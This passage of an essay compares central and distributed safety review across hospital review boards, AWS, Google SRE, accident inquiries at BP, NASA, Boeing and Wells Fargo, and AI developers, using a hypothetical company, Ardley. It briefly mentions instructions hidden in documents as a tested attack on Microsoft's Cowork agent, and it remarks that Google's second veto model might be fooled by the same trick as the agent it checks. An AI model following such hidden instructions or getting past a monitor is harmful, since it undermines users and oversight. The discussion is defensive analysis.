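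Many of those interviewed thought the problem was exaggerated. One chair said that "everybody has the same Starbucks", and suspected that hospitals talked about local differences to protect their own authority. Others saw an advantage in using a distant board. The 2011 study describes a vice-dean who tried to use his position to get a favourable review from his own institution's board. The board resisted and watched his later studies more closely, but a distant board would have had less reason to care who he was.

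### Repeated reviews and returned tasks

Green and colleagues summarise a 2022 workshop where specialists from 47 organisations discussed why single review boards were not working as intended. Most hospitals still made researchers submit each study internally, and some of these internal reviews were as thorough as the review they were supposed to replace.

Hospitals have sensible reasons for some of this. A hospital has to know what research is going on in its wards, whether it has enough nurses for it, and whether its radiation and drug safety committees have agreed. It also remains responsible if something goes wrong, which gives it a reason to repeat the ethics review. If Ardley's headquarters approves the toy but the toy's manager will take the blame for an injury, he has good reason to check everything again.

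The central board can also lack the power it needs, because it may act against a study but the researcher's own hospital keeps authority over the researcher. The hospital may then have to deal with misconduct using the board's findings, perhaps without all the facts.

Linke and colleagues describe the first ten years of the central review board at StrokeNet, an NIH network for stroke trials. The board approved 13 main trials, and more than 800 research sites signed agreements to rely on it. The network's grant pays for a liaison to keep information moving, and the board has told hospitals in writing not to repeat its review. It has also returned some work to them. In a sample of ten sites in one trial, 29 of the 48 changes the board had approved were only changes of staff. Hospitals now check most staff themselves, and the board checks only lead researchers and people with a declared conflict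 of interest.

The central board still had capacity problems because it belongs to a public university that cannot hire quickly, so in 2020 the network brought in an independent board to review some of its studies. Linke and colleagues call the central board a success, but several of them help to run it, and they do not compare their network with a similar one that kept local review.

### The missing count of injuries

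None of this shows whether participants are safer under central or local review. In 2019, Klitzman and colleagues knew of no published research that had directly examined the quality of central boards' reviews. StrokeNet's central board receives reports of injuries, complaints and unexpected problems, but Linke and colleagues, in their 2026 account, do not say whether these were rarer than they would have been under local boards.

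Part of the difficulty is that speed can be measured from two dates, while injuries to patients are hard to trace to a board's decision. An injury may come from the treatment, the illness or a surgeon's mistake, and a careful board will still approve some studies in which people are hurt. To compare injuries under central and local review, researchers would need to assign a large number of similar studies at random to one or the other. Sending both kinds of board a few protocols with known flaws and counting how many each kind noticed would be much cheaper. Ardley could similarly plant faulty products among its reviewers' ordinary work.

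The boards would have to agree to this, and many avoid being studied. Klitzman's *When IRBs Say No to Participating* reports that only 20 of the 49 boards his group approached took part in any form. Nine of the 11 academic boards agreed, but only seven of the 30 commercial boards did, and the four largest commercial boards all declined. The published evidence therefore mainly describes boards that were willing to be studied.

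### Security Guardians at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, requires a central security engineer to review each product before launch. The number of products grew faster than the company could hire security engineers, so products waited for review. In one of two posts about its response, AWS explains that engineers were also finding problems late in development, when they cost more to fix.

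That response was the Security Guardians, developers who volunteer and train as security champions on their own teams. *How AWS built the Security Guardians program* (2023) describes how a Guardian helps the team work out possible attacks during the design stage, then makes sure the team builds the defences. The Guardian also makes the first check of the file that goes to the central engineers. AWS has therefore moved much of the preparation to the product teams, while the central engineers still carry out the final review. AWS gives its customers the same advice in *SEC11-BP08 Build a program that embeds security ownership in workload teams*.

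AWS reports that teams with a Guardian have 22.5% fewer medium- and high-severity findings during review, and that reviewing their new services or features takes about 26.9% less time. These figures do not come from a trial, and the AWS post does not explain how the comparison was made or how many products it covered. Guardians are volunteers, so the teams that have one may already have been more careful about security.

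A fall in findings can also have more than one explanation. Suppose a typical product used to arrive with ten faults, and the central engineers found eight of them. The table shows two hypothetical ways their findings could fall by 22.5%.

| Situation | Faults on arrival | Found in review | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Guardians | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Guardians get more faults fixed beforehand | 7.75 | 6.2 | 1.55 |
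| Engineers trust the Guardian and look less closely | 10 | 6.2 | 3.8 |

Review would probably become faster under either explanation, so the second figure does not show which is right. AWS prefers the first, which is plausible because a team with trained help from the start should make fewer mistakes. The number of serious faults found after launch would be better evidence, but the post does not include it.

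### Readiness reviews and shared platforms at Google

Google has a central group of site reliability engineers, who keep its online services running. A team of them carries out a production readiness review before taking over a service from its developers. Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* describes the procedure. A few engineers study the service's design and past failures, and write a checklist for it. They agree on improvements with the developers, help make them, and then train their colleagues to run the service.

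Unlike a central gate, the original version of the review usually took place after a service had launched. Developers could release a service without the review, but they would have to keep running the service themselves. The reliability engineers could therefore refuse the work without stopping the product.

Each takeover typically occupied two or three engineers for six to nine months. The work grew in proportion to the number of services, and Google was dividing its software into more and more small ones. In the Ardley calculation, hiring a sixth reviewer was enough to fix the central queue, but Google found that it could never hire enough experienced engineers. Google also learned less from the reviews than it might have. Each service had its own code for common jobs such as logging, so engineers could not easily copy a fix from one service to the next.

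Google also tried kinds of help that took less work. For a launch review, one or two engineers would spend a few hours on the design and then advise the developers about its risky parts. The company accepts that nobody can understand a system deeply in a few hours. For important new services, reliability engineers joined during the design stage, when changes were still easy to make. Joining early probably made the reviews more useful, but it didn't reduce the number of services needing attention.

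The larger change was to put the safeguards into shared software. Reliability engineers built standard modules for monitoring, logging and handling excess traffic, and developers built their products on them. Automatic tests could then check whether a product followed the conventions. A takeover now usually needed one engineer for one quarter, compared with between four and nine engineer-quarters before, assuming full-time work in both cases. Services that would never get a reliability team could use the same modules.

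Google still used all the older methods, including human review, alongside the platform. Google's account doesn't report whether outages became rarer. It is also about a decade old, since the publisher says a rewritten edition of *Site Reliability Engineering* will explain how practice has changed in the ten years since the first. A fault in a shared module could affect every service that uses it, just as one reviewer's mistake could affect forty products. Reviewers using Google's old checklist had to ask whether an update would reach too much of the system at once, which offers some protection.

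Ardley could build a similar platform to record every action the model takes, limit what each product is allowed to do, and let headquarters withdraw a faulty version of the model from all five lines. Reviewers would no longer have to check how each team had built these safeguards, but the teams would still need their own versions of some of them. For example, headquarters can safely cut off the chatbot mid-sentence, but it should not cut off a robot that is holding a crate above somebody's head.

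### Products with less in common

The single-board rule was designed for one protocol at many hospitals. That is more like reviewing Ardley's robot for use in fifty warehouses than reviewing a robot, a toy and a radiology assistant. The rule gives some support to examining the shared model once at headquarters, with each product line reporting what is different about its users and setting, but much less to putting all product-level review in one office.

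The specialists at the 2022 workshop made a similar distinction. They thought separate local reviews might be better for projects in which the sites do very different work, such as when one gives patients a drug, another only takes scans and a third analyses tissue samples. Most of the specialists had experience of single boards, and the organisers were promoting the system, so this view is unlikely to reflect only hospitals' desire to keep control of reviews.

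A central board can handle some variety by consulting outside experts. StrokeNet's board consulted specialists from a children's hospital when a study included minors. Ardley's headquarters could ask a radiologist about the radiology assistant in the same way, as long as it recognised which questions needed one. The large commercial boards probably review the widest range of research, so they might provide the best evidence on how much variety a central board can handle this way, but they declined to be studied.

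AWS's products differ in purpose, but its reviewers look for similar weaknesses in most of them. A Guardian programme should therefore transfer fairly well to a hazard such as prompt injection, which threatens both the coding agent and the robot. It would transfer less well to the toy's hazards. A champion there would need to know how young children treat a talking toy, and so would the central engineer who checks the champion's work. Ardley would have to run several training programmes and perhaps hire several kinds of central reviewer.

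Google's platform handled what its services had in common, while developers remained responsible for faults in their own application code. Google's *SRE Engagement Model*, a chapter in a companion book, says that central reliability teams are less effective when they cover too large and complex a field. Ardley would probably run into the same limit. As its platform took over the routine checks, fewer questions would reach the human reviewers, but those questions would have less in common. Each might then take longer to answer, so headquarters' workload might fall more slowly than the number of reviews.

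## Accident investigations and court cases

Google and Amazon chose what to publish about their reviews. After a serious accident, investigators can often demand documents and question staff, so they may learn things a company would not volunteer, such as which warnings reached headquarters and what happened to them. Four such investigations, three about physical safety and one about misconduct at a bank, concern organisations that split the checking between a central authority and the people doing the work. Delaware's courts have also ruled on how closely a company's directors must monitor safety.

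### Local safety and central budgets at BP

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. At the board's urging, BP set up and paid for an outside inquiry, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker.

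BP gave its refinery managers a lot of freedom over safety. The Baker Panel found that headquarters had not made clear what it expected of them on process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. But headquarters controlled the money. Soon after BP acquired the Texas City refinery in its merger with the oil company Amoco, it ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending across its refineries, according to a CBS News report on the Chemical Safety Board's findings. The board concluded that cost-cutting by Amoco and then BP had left Texas City "vulnerable to a catastrophe".

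A uniform budget cut treats worn-out and well-maintained plants alike, which is the kind of mistake Hayek expected from distant planners. Setting a budget can override all five decision rights in safety review, though it isn't one of them, because a plant manager who can order a repair but has no money for it has formal authority but very little real authority.

BP's headquarters had plenty of warnings. Dittrick (2007) reported in *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* that the company's own audits and investigations had already found many of the problems behind the Texas City accident. When the Baker Panel finished its work, the Chemical Safety Board's chairman said in *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board* that BP executives had known of safety problems at Texas City before the explosion.

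One reason they did not do more may be that they were watching the wrong number. CBS News reported that the Baker Panel found BP had reduced personal injuries and mistaken this for good process safety. Falls and cuts happen often enough to count every year, but explosions are rare. A refinery that can expect one explosion in 50 years has an 82% chance of going ten years without one (0.98¹⁰), so a decade without an explosion is weak evidence that it is safe. Ardley's headquarters could make the same mistake if it judged the warehouse robot's safety by how many bruises the robot causes.

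The U.S. Chemical Safety Board blamed the Texas City accident on deficiencies "at all levels" of BP, which disputed parts of the report. The accident is therefore weak evidence for either centralisation or decentralisation. Moving safety decisions to headquarters would not have helped much if the same executives still wanted the 25% cut. Leaving everything to the site, including the budget, would have prevented the cut, but nobody outside the site could then have challenged its decisions.

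The Baker Panel made ten recommendations, including that an independent monitor report to BP's directors for five years. The panel also looked beyond Texas City, and EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership* (2007) quotes its finding that BP had not adequately established process safety as a core value across its five US refineries.

### Safety staff who depended on the shuttle programme

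The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit the wing during launch and made a hole that let in hot gas. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but the programme's managers did not obtain them.

The shuttle programme had authority over nearly all the relevant decisions. It controlled the technical standards, could waive them, and paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to check it. Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam but did little to challenge the managers who ran them.

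A presidential commission had warned NASA about this arrangement after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, criticising the agency's "silent safety" programme for its lack of staff, independence and authority. Seventeen years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find a much more vigorous programme, but did not. NASA had plenty of safety rules, but the board complained that managers deferred to "layered and cumbersome regulations rather than the fundamentals of safety". Someone at headquarters who checked only whether the paperwork was complete could have concluded that the programme was under tight control.

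*Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* reports that the board traced the accident partly to the White House, Congress and NASA headquarters, which had created "resource and schedule strains". Warwick notes that the shuttle's budget and workforce had shrunk by 40% in the 1990s.

This complicates the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's best-known proposal, the independent technical authority, because an authority funded by headquarters would depend on people who had helped create the schedule pressure. The board also wanted an independent safety organisation with authority over safety staff at every level, according to Spaceflight Now. It recommended that NASA prepare a detailed plan for both before the shuttle flew again and report to Congress on them every year. Annual reports would make it harder for headquarters to underfund the authority unnoticed, but the protection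 is modest because Congress was also listed among those responsible for the strains.

### Certification by the manufacturer's own staff

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The central authority was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, which sets the standards for new aircraft and certifies that they meet them. It authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do part of the checking on its behalf.

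These authorised representatives resemble the champions in a hub-and-spoke design, except that the hub they work for is outside the company that pays their salaries.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, examines how Boeing employees represented the FAA in certifying the aircraft. According to a summary by Business Jet Traveler, it found "inherent conflicts of interest" and several cases in which these representatives had not given the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. In 2016 one representative raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them on to the FAA, and the concerns did not lead to adequate design changes.

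In this episode, someone with the right knowledge saw a problem but reported it only to the employer. A champion in Ardley's coding team might do the same, raising a hazard with the team's manager and feeling that this was enough. Whether headquarters heard about it would then depend on the manager.

The committee also criticised Boeing for withholding what it knew about pilots' reactions. Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will respond to the fault within four seconds. Boeing had information that cast doubt on this, but no legal duty to share it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft without hard evidence on reaction times, some of which already existed. But the agency would first have had to know that the assumption was worth questioning. The committee blamed Boeing's engineers, its management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA"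 in its press release, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

Later in 2020 Congress tightened the system, for example by requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and forbidding them to interfere with representatives. It kept delegation, probably because the FAA could never hire enough specialists to replace it. The law also did not end the conflict of interest. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), a Delaware court ruling, describes an internal Boeing report from 2023 that still listed interference with representatives as a risk and mentioned continuing allegations of it.

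### Risk staff inside the sales divisions at Wells Fargo

Pressure to meet sales targets led employees in Wells Fargo's retail division, the Community Bank, to open accounts that customers had not asked for. Wells Fargo's independent directors investigated, and their lawyers conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents, according to the bank's 2017 *Board Report*.

Wells Fargo's directors mainly blamed the division's sales culture and the way it measured performance. They also blamed the bank's decentralised structure, which gave the division's leaders too much autonomy. According to the bank's announcement of the findings, the business units had their own risk and personnel functions, and the rest of the company tended to defer to the units. The risk staff best placed to challenge the sales targets therefore worked for the executives who had set them.

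Wells Fargo's corporate centre had known for years that something was wrong. In 2004 a corporate security team outside the division reported that staff felt they could not meet their goals "without gaming the system" and feared losing their jobs, according to the directors' report, quoted by Shared Assessments. *Best Banker in America Blamed for Wells Fargo Sales Scandal*, in Financial Advisor, says that a much later briefing left board members believing the bank had dismissed 200 to 300 people for sales abuses, mostly in southern California. A 2016 settlement with regulators put the number at about 5,300.

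The central offices at both BP and Wells Fargo had enough information to ask harder questions. The pressure that made the warnings inconvenient came from headquarters at BP, but from the division at Wells Fargo. Dessein's model favours taking the decision away from the unit in the Wells Fargo situation.

The directors criticised their own board for not centralising the risk functions sooner and for not demanding more detailed reports. The bank has since centralised the risk functions, ended sales targets, changed how it pays branch staff and separated the jobs of chairman and chief executive. Ending the targets removed the main reason to cheat, so false accounts would probably have become rarer even if every risk officer had stayed in the divisions.

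The directors' diagnosis also calls for caution because they were partly investigating themselves. According to the California Assembly Banking and Finance Committee, the four directors who oversaw the inquiry included the board's chair, its vice-chair and the chair of its risk committee. Blaming a division's excessive autonomy is more comfortable for a board than blaming its own inattention, although the directors did admit to some inattention too. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that they had failed to identify the root causes at all.

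### Directors' duty to oversee safety

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts often decide what directors owe their company. Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf. Under a doctrine from the 1996 Caremark case, directors are liable if they set up no system for reporting problems to them, or if they have one and consciously ignore it. Shareholders must show bad faith, which is much harder than showing that the directors did a poor job.

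Lawsuits accusing directors of failing to oversee their company rarely succeed, but the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) let one go ahead. After a listeria outbreak in 2015, Blue Bell, a large ice-cream maker, recalled all its products, temporarily closed all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. According to the lawsuit, nothing required managers to tell the directors about food safety. Managers reported on operations in general and decided for themselves whether to include food safety, as JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Allows Caremark* explains. The court held that leaving this to managers was not enough when compliance was "essential and mission critical".

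A court can infer bad faith if directors made no effort to stay informed about a compliance issue "intrinsically critical to the company's business operation", according to the test quoted in Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). The judges were deciding only whether the claim could proceed, so they took the shareholder's account as true, and no trial had established the facts.

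Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, when she allowed shareholders to sue over the MAX crashes. They alleged that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before the crashes and did not discuss the subject regularly. In the settlement, Boeing received $237.5 million, because the shareholders had sued on its behalf, and agreed to change how its directors oversaw safety. Boeing is the best-documented test of reform among the four cases because Zurn had to examine the results of these changes five years later.

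### Boeing's reforms and the missing bolts

Under the settlement, as Zurn describes it, Boeing created a committee of independent directors to oversee the safety of its aircraft. It also set up a central safety organisation that answered to both the chief engineer and the committee. At least three directors had to have relevant expertise. By 2022 the board was discussing aircraft safety at every meeting, and the committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Directors were supposed to hear of any significant incident within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable.

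On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. The supplier Spirit AeroSystems had delivered the aircraft's fuselage with defective rivets, and Boeing workers had removed four bolts and opened the panel to reach the rivets. Nobody on the job that day had experience with these panels. After the rivets were replaced, Boeing workers closed the panel without the bolts, did not record removing them, and did not have the work inspected. An FAA audit afterwards found 97 alleged failures to comply with the agency's rules.

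Boeing's directors had received a lot of information about manufacturing, including rework, inexperienced staff and poor records. They were repeatedly told about "stamping", in which employees certify that they have completed a step. Boeing tried new training, simpler instructions and better tracking tools, but in 2023 managers told the board that the rate of faulty stamping had stayed steady since 2021 and that their efforts had not yet brought meaningful improvement.

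Hayek's worry about statistics fits this case well. The directors saw a high-priority risk called "Production & Quality", which included stamping. They also saw that the FAA had sent Boeing formal notices, but the shareholders could not show that anyone had told the directors what the notices were about. The risk category was accurate and prominently displayed, but it could still obscure the important fact that a crew might remove bolts without recording it.

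Under Boeing's "Gold Coin" scheme, which resembles the planted faults suggested for Ardley, staff deliberately left debris in aircraft to see whether inspectors would find it. This is a sensible way to measure how much inspectors miss, but it would not have prevented the panel failure, because nobody asked an inspector to look at the panel. Ardley would therefore have to test both whether its product teams send dangerous cases for review and whether the reviewers recognise them.

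In August 2026 Zurn dismissed the new claim. She held that a red flag must resemble what later went wrong and must warn of lawbreaking or serious harm so clearly that ignoring it implies bad faith. Most of what the directors had seen concerned ordinary business risks or problems managers were already working on. The shareholders had filled 95 pages with routine reports, and she declined to treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty.

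That was probably the right legal decision, since directors would otherwise have a reason to ask for fewer reports. But it settles only whether they acted in bad faith. The facts in the ruling are discouraging about whether the reforms made aircraft safer, because the board received information and paid attention to it, yet at least one of the problems it followed for three years hardly improved. In Boeing's defence, it had lost many experienced workers because of the pandemic, which also disrupted its suppliers, and nobody knows how many accidents it would have had under the old arrangements.

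### "Mission critical" with many unrelated products

Blue Bell's directors could hardly claim that food safety was a minor issue. According to Foley & Lardner's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards*, the court stressed that the company made a single product and could thrive only if customers trusted it to be safe. Boeing makes more than airliners, but their safety is obviously central to its business. Neither court had to decide what is critical for a company like Ardley.

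Suppose the children's toy brings in 2% of Ardley's revenue. If "critical" means that the company could not survive without it, the directors could leave the toy to its manager, even though it may be the product most likely to harm a child. The shared model would clearly count, because a serious flaw in it could stop all five lines at once. If "critical" refers to the harm a product could do, the toy, the robot and the radiology assistant all count. The wording of the test in *Marchand* fits the first reading better, but a company that cares about the public should use the second, whatever the courts decide.

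The courts also treat legal risk and business risk differently. Directors who knowingly let the company break the law can be liable, but judges leave it to them to weigh ordinary business risks. Zurn relied heavily on this distinction, which may suit aircraft, because they have detailed regulations, but suits new AI products less well. If the toy unlawfully collected children's data and Ardley's directors ignored it, they could be liable. If children were becoming unhealthily attached to the toy and no rule forbade this, a court might call it a business risk. Fear of a lawsuit would therefore push the board to focus on hazards that the law already covers.

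Even conscientious directors have limited time. Boeing's safety committee met about nine times a year, counting the extra meetings after the panel blew off, and it dealt with one broad kind of product. Giving each of Ardley's five lines the same attention would take about 45 meetings a year. The directors would have to let somebody choose what they see, and if managers made that choice, the directors would be in the same position as Blue Bell's board.

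The directors could avoid some of this by deciding in advance which events every product line must report. A serious injury, a regulator's order or a release that went ahead over a reviewer's objection would go to them automatically. A director needs no knowledge of radiology to set such a rule, and a product manager has little room to interpret it. Boeing's 24-hour rule is an example. Such rules work only after something has happened. Nobody would have reported the night shift's habit of leaving the robot switched on, so the directors would also need to send people to the warehouses from time to time.

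### What happened after the other reforms

The record since the other three cases is mixed, and harder to read than Boeing's.

| Organisation | Main change | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| BP | Independent monitor reporting to the directors | In 2009 the federal workplace safety agency proposed an $87 million fine over hazards at Texas City, many of which BP had agreed to fix. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded, killing 11 people |
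| NASA | Technical authorities outside the programmes | The shuttle flew 22 more missions without another loss, and retired in 2011 |
| Wells Fargo | Central risk functions, and no sales targets | In 2018 the Federal Reserve capped the bank's growth until its governance and controls improved. It lifted the cap in 2025 |

The fine is the more direct evidence on BP, because it concerned the Texas City refinery itself. The Baker Panel had not examined Deepwater Horizon, an offshore drilling rig, but the accident there suggests that BP's other businesses had not learned enough from Texas City. This is a concern for a company with unrelated products, where a lesson from the toy team's accident may look irrelevant to the robot team.

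NASA flew all 22 shuttle missions after Columbia safely, but that is too few to judge whether the risk fell. Two of the first 113 shuttle flights ended in disaster. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about 68% ((111/113)²²). NASA had also flown 87 missions safely between Challenger and Columbia, yet the Columbia investigators found that the safety organisation still had many of its old weaknesses.

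Wells Fargo's regulator took seven years to be satisfied with the bank's controls, which suggests that centralising a risk function can take more than a single reorganisation. It is unclear whether the central structure prevented misconduct, because the bank had also dropped its sales targets.

### Accidents without a comparison group

All four organisations are discussed here because they had serious accidents. Nobody has counted the organisations that had similar structures and no disaster, and without that count, a pattern shared by all four can mean very little. Suppose 90% of large organisations have a weak central safety office. If weakness made no difference to safety, four accidents chosen at random would all come from organisations with weak offices 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If only half of organisations had weak offices, this would happen 6% of the time, and the pattern would be much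 stronger evidence that weakness affects safety. Accident reports almost never give the share of organisations that have weak offices.

The Baker Panel came closest to supplying a comparison, because it inspected all five of BP's US refineries, including the one that exploded. It found shortcomings in process safety at each. This supports the view that the cause lay partly with the company and not only with one site. The other four refineries had broadly similar weaknesses but no disaster on the scale of Texas City, so the weaknesses made an accident more likely but not inevitable. To find out how much more likely, the panel would have needed to inspect other companies' refineries too.

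How far back investigators look also affects what they find. *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts* reports the board's complaint that inquiries too often blame only the last step in a complex process. The board instead examined decades of budgets, politics and habits. This is more informative than blaming the foam that struck the shuttle, but investigators who looked hard enough could probably find budget cuts and unheeded memos in any large organisation. Perrow would add that in some systems the accident would have happened eventually under any structure.

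Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the important warning easy to pick out. When Wells Fargo's security team wrote its warning in 2004, the bank's executives must have been receiving many others, most of which presumably turned out to be unimportant. Boeing's lawyers told the court that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." They had an obvious interest in saying so, but a headquarters that stopped a product after every warning would block many safe products.

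A company can reduce this problem by writing down its judgements before it knows the outcome. When a warning arrived, Ardley's reviewers could record how likely they thought it was to lead to serious harm and what they decided to do about it. After a few hundred warnings, headquarters would have a record of the false alarms as well as the disasters, and could check whether the warnings rated most dangerous had turned out worse.

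## How AI developers organise review across their products

Most of what outsiders know about safety review at AI developers comes from the companies themselves, and they choose what to publish. Two of the fullest accounts are Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) and Google's *Progress Report* (2026). The radio journalists Allyn and Bond drew on internal Meta documents for *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025). In March 2026 Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer, published the company's own account, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*.

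The table sorts these accounts by the five decision rights. All of the Microsoft and Google entries, and much of the Meta column, are the companies' own claims.

| Decision right | Microsoft | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | One central standard, with extra requirements for certain kinds of AI | Central policies and frameworks | Central rules, which people write and software applies |
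| Testing | Product teams; central teams for high-impact cases | Central testing teams, among others | Product teams answer questions; software scans proposals and code |
| Approving release | Central review; no named decision-maker | One forum for models; central reviews and several forums for applications | Software in most cases; people for new or complex ones |
| Checking compliance | Central records and quality control | Monitoring after launch | Audits of automated decisions |
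| Stopping | Central incident response; no named decision-maker | No named decision-maker | No named decision-maker |

The bottom row is the least specific because, although all three companies say they monitor their products after release, none says who can withdraw a product if the product team objects.

### Champions and a central office at Microsoft

Microsoft combines a hub-and-spoke structure with triage. Its president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead a Responsible AI Council of senior executives from every part of the business. Leaders in each division put the policies into practice, with help from champions in the product groups. A central Office of Responsible AI works with product teams on the riskiest uses, and a central red team attacks products to find weaknesses.

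The council holds oversight meetings once a quarter. Microsoft counted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases from July 2025 to June 2026, or about 600 per meeting, so the council can't be judging ordinary releases. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it may have formal authority over them, but real authority must lie with the champions, the central reviewers and whoever writes the sorting rules.

More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite the standard that these cases must meet. Its "core" requirements apply to every model, platform and application. Other requirements apply only in certain scenarios, such as when an AI system acts by itself, or when it holds open-ended conversations and remembers its user. In the second scenario, teams must use techniques that prevent the system from behaving like a person, and must add safeguards for young people. At Ardley, rules like these would apply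 to the chatbot and the toy but not the robot.

This seems a reasonable way to write one standard for different products, but someone at headquarters has to think of each scenario first. In 2025 Microsoft started a programme to advise teams on new capabilities whose risks its formal policy may not yet cover, which suggests it is aware of this problem.

An employee answers a few factual questions about a product, and software sends them the requirements that match. This is close to the factual sorting suggested for Ardley. A team can still answer truthfully and leave out something important, as with the robot's power switch. Microsoft has added quality control to the sorting, but doesn't publish how often it finds a case that was sorted wrongly.

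A product also needs a Sensitive Uses review if it could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Because these criteria describe harms rather than types of product, headquarters can apply them equally to a hospital tool and a factory alarm.

The Sensitive Uses team has handled over 1,900 cases since 2019. It handled more than 450 of them in the year to June 2026, nearly double the annual average for the earlier years. Unless the number of reviewers also rose, either each review has become quicker or product teams are waiting longer.

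Nearly 30% of those 450 cases were products each made for one particular customer. About 21% of these were in healthcare and life sciences and 10% in financial services, or roughly 28 and 13 cases a year. A reviewer handling all the healthcare cases would see a new one about every two weeks and could learn a fair amount about hospitals. A finance reviewer would see about one a month. Specialists at headquarters could therefore reduce the unfamiliarity that made pooled review so slow in the Ardley calculation, but only in fields that come up often.

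The red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. If each one examined a different case, it reached about 4% of the 2,500 cases. However, the 2,500 figure covers July 2025 to June 2026. Microsoft says red-team testing grew by a factor of 1.5 in a year. At that rate, the team would have carried out about 122 operations over the same period, raising the share to 4.9%.

Even this estimate is rough. Several operations may have targeted the same product, which would lower the share. An operation on a shared model could reveal a weakness in dozens of products, but it would not show what each product lets the model do. More than nine in ten cases probably had no red-team operation on the product itself. That may be fine if most of them were small changes, but it makes the review depend heavily on sorting cases correctly.

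Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings for office workers, had a Sensitive Uses review because it can take actions. Staff from the red team and the Sensitive Uses team identified the main risks, including instructions hidden in documents, and the team building Cowork then ran the tests. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" to such attacks but gives no figure or baseline.

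Copilot Health, which answers medical questions and can draw on a user's health records, posed a different risk. A user with a sore calf may not mention a recent long-haul flight, so even a factually correct answer could miss the danger. The product team and the central office identified this risk together, and the team made the product ask follow-up questions. More than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries and members of the public helped assess it. The central office knew to ask for a review, but most of the medical knowledge came from outside the office.

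Both examples fit the theory fairly well, since the central office supplied general knowledge of AI hazards and the product teams did the testing that depended on the setting. But Microsoft picked the examples, and neither includes a disagreement between a product team and the central office, so they can't show which side would prevail in one.

Microsoft, too, does some model-level testing outside headquarters. The team that developed its image generator, MAI-Image-1, tested the model first without its safety filters and then with them. It found that the model sometimes drew children the user hadn't asked for, for example in response to a request for "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made a filter stricter, accepting that it would also block some harmless pictures. The next version went through a further round of central evaluation before Microsoft offered it to outside developers,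 and the teams that put the models into applications added their own safeguards.

### Separate gates for models and products at Google

Google reviews models and applications separately. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, approves model releases. Applications go through launch software, central reviews by risk experts and various forums that deal only with applications.

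Aghion and Tirole's formula favours an arrangement like this, because what the first forum learns about a model applies to every product that uses it. But the forums could misunderstand each other when a model is handed over. DeepMind's forum might approve a model on the assumption that each product will filter its answers, while a product forum might take the approval to mean that filters are unnecessary. Google doesn't explain what the first forum tells the others, or whether a product forum can refuse a model that DeepMind has approved.

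Separate product forums may also treat similar products differently, as hospital review boards did with the same study. The central expert reviews could limit this. Google could check for such differences by sending the same file to two forums and comparing their decisions.

Google's Content Adversarial Red Team completed over 350 exercises in 2025, and another central team tests new kinds of systems, such as advanced agents. It is unclear whether this is more testing than Microsoft's 100 operations, because an "exercise" and an "operation" may involve very different amounts of work. Google doesn't give the number of launches, so outsiders can't work out what share of them a red team examined.

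Safeguards vary widely by product. When Google let its Gemini model carry out tasks in the Chrome browser, it added a second AI model that can veto any action that doesn't match what the user wanted. It also made Gemini ask the user before paying for something or posting on social media. Google describes the second model as an independent reviewer, but if the two models shared much of their training, the same trick might fool both.

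Review worked differently for Google's tool for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Google first checked the model's accuracy with medical professionals, then studied how well it worked on patients in India and Thailand. Local companies obtained regulatory clearance to use it in clinics there. Regulators and partners therefore supplied scrutiny that would have been hard to provide from headquarters.

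Ardley could expect similar help with its radiology assistant. The toy usually wouldn't need a regulator's approval before going on sale, so its safety would depend more on Ardley's own review.

Google also has an AGI Futures Council, which includes senior managers and members of the board of its parent company, Alphabet. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is, roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The council makes recommendations about long-term risks, so it holds none of the five rights.

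### Automated review at Meta

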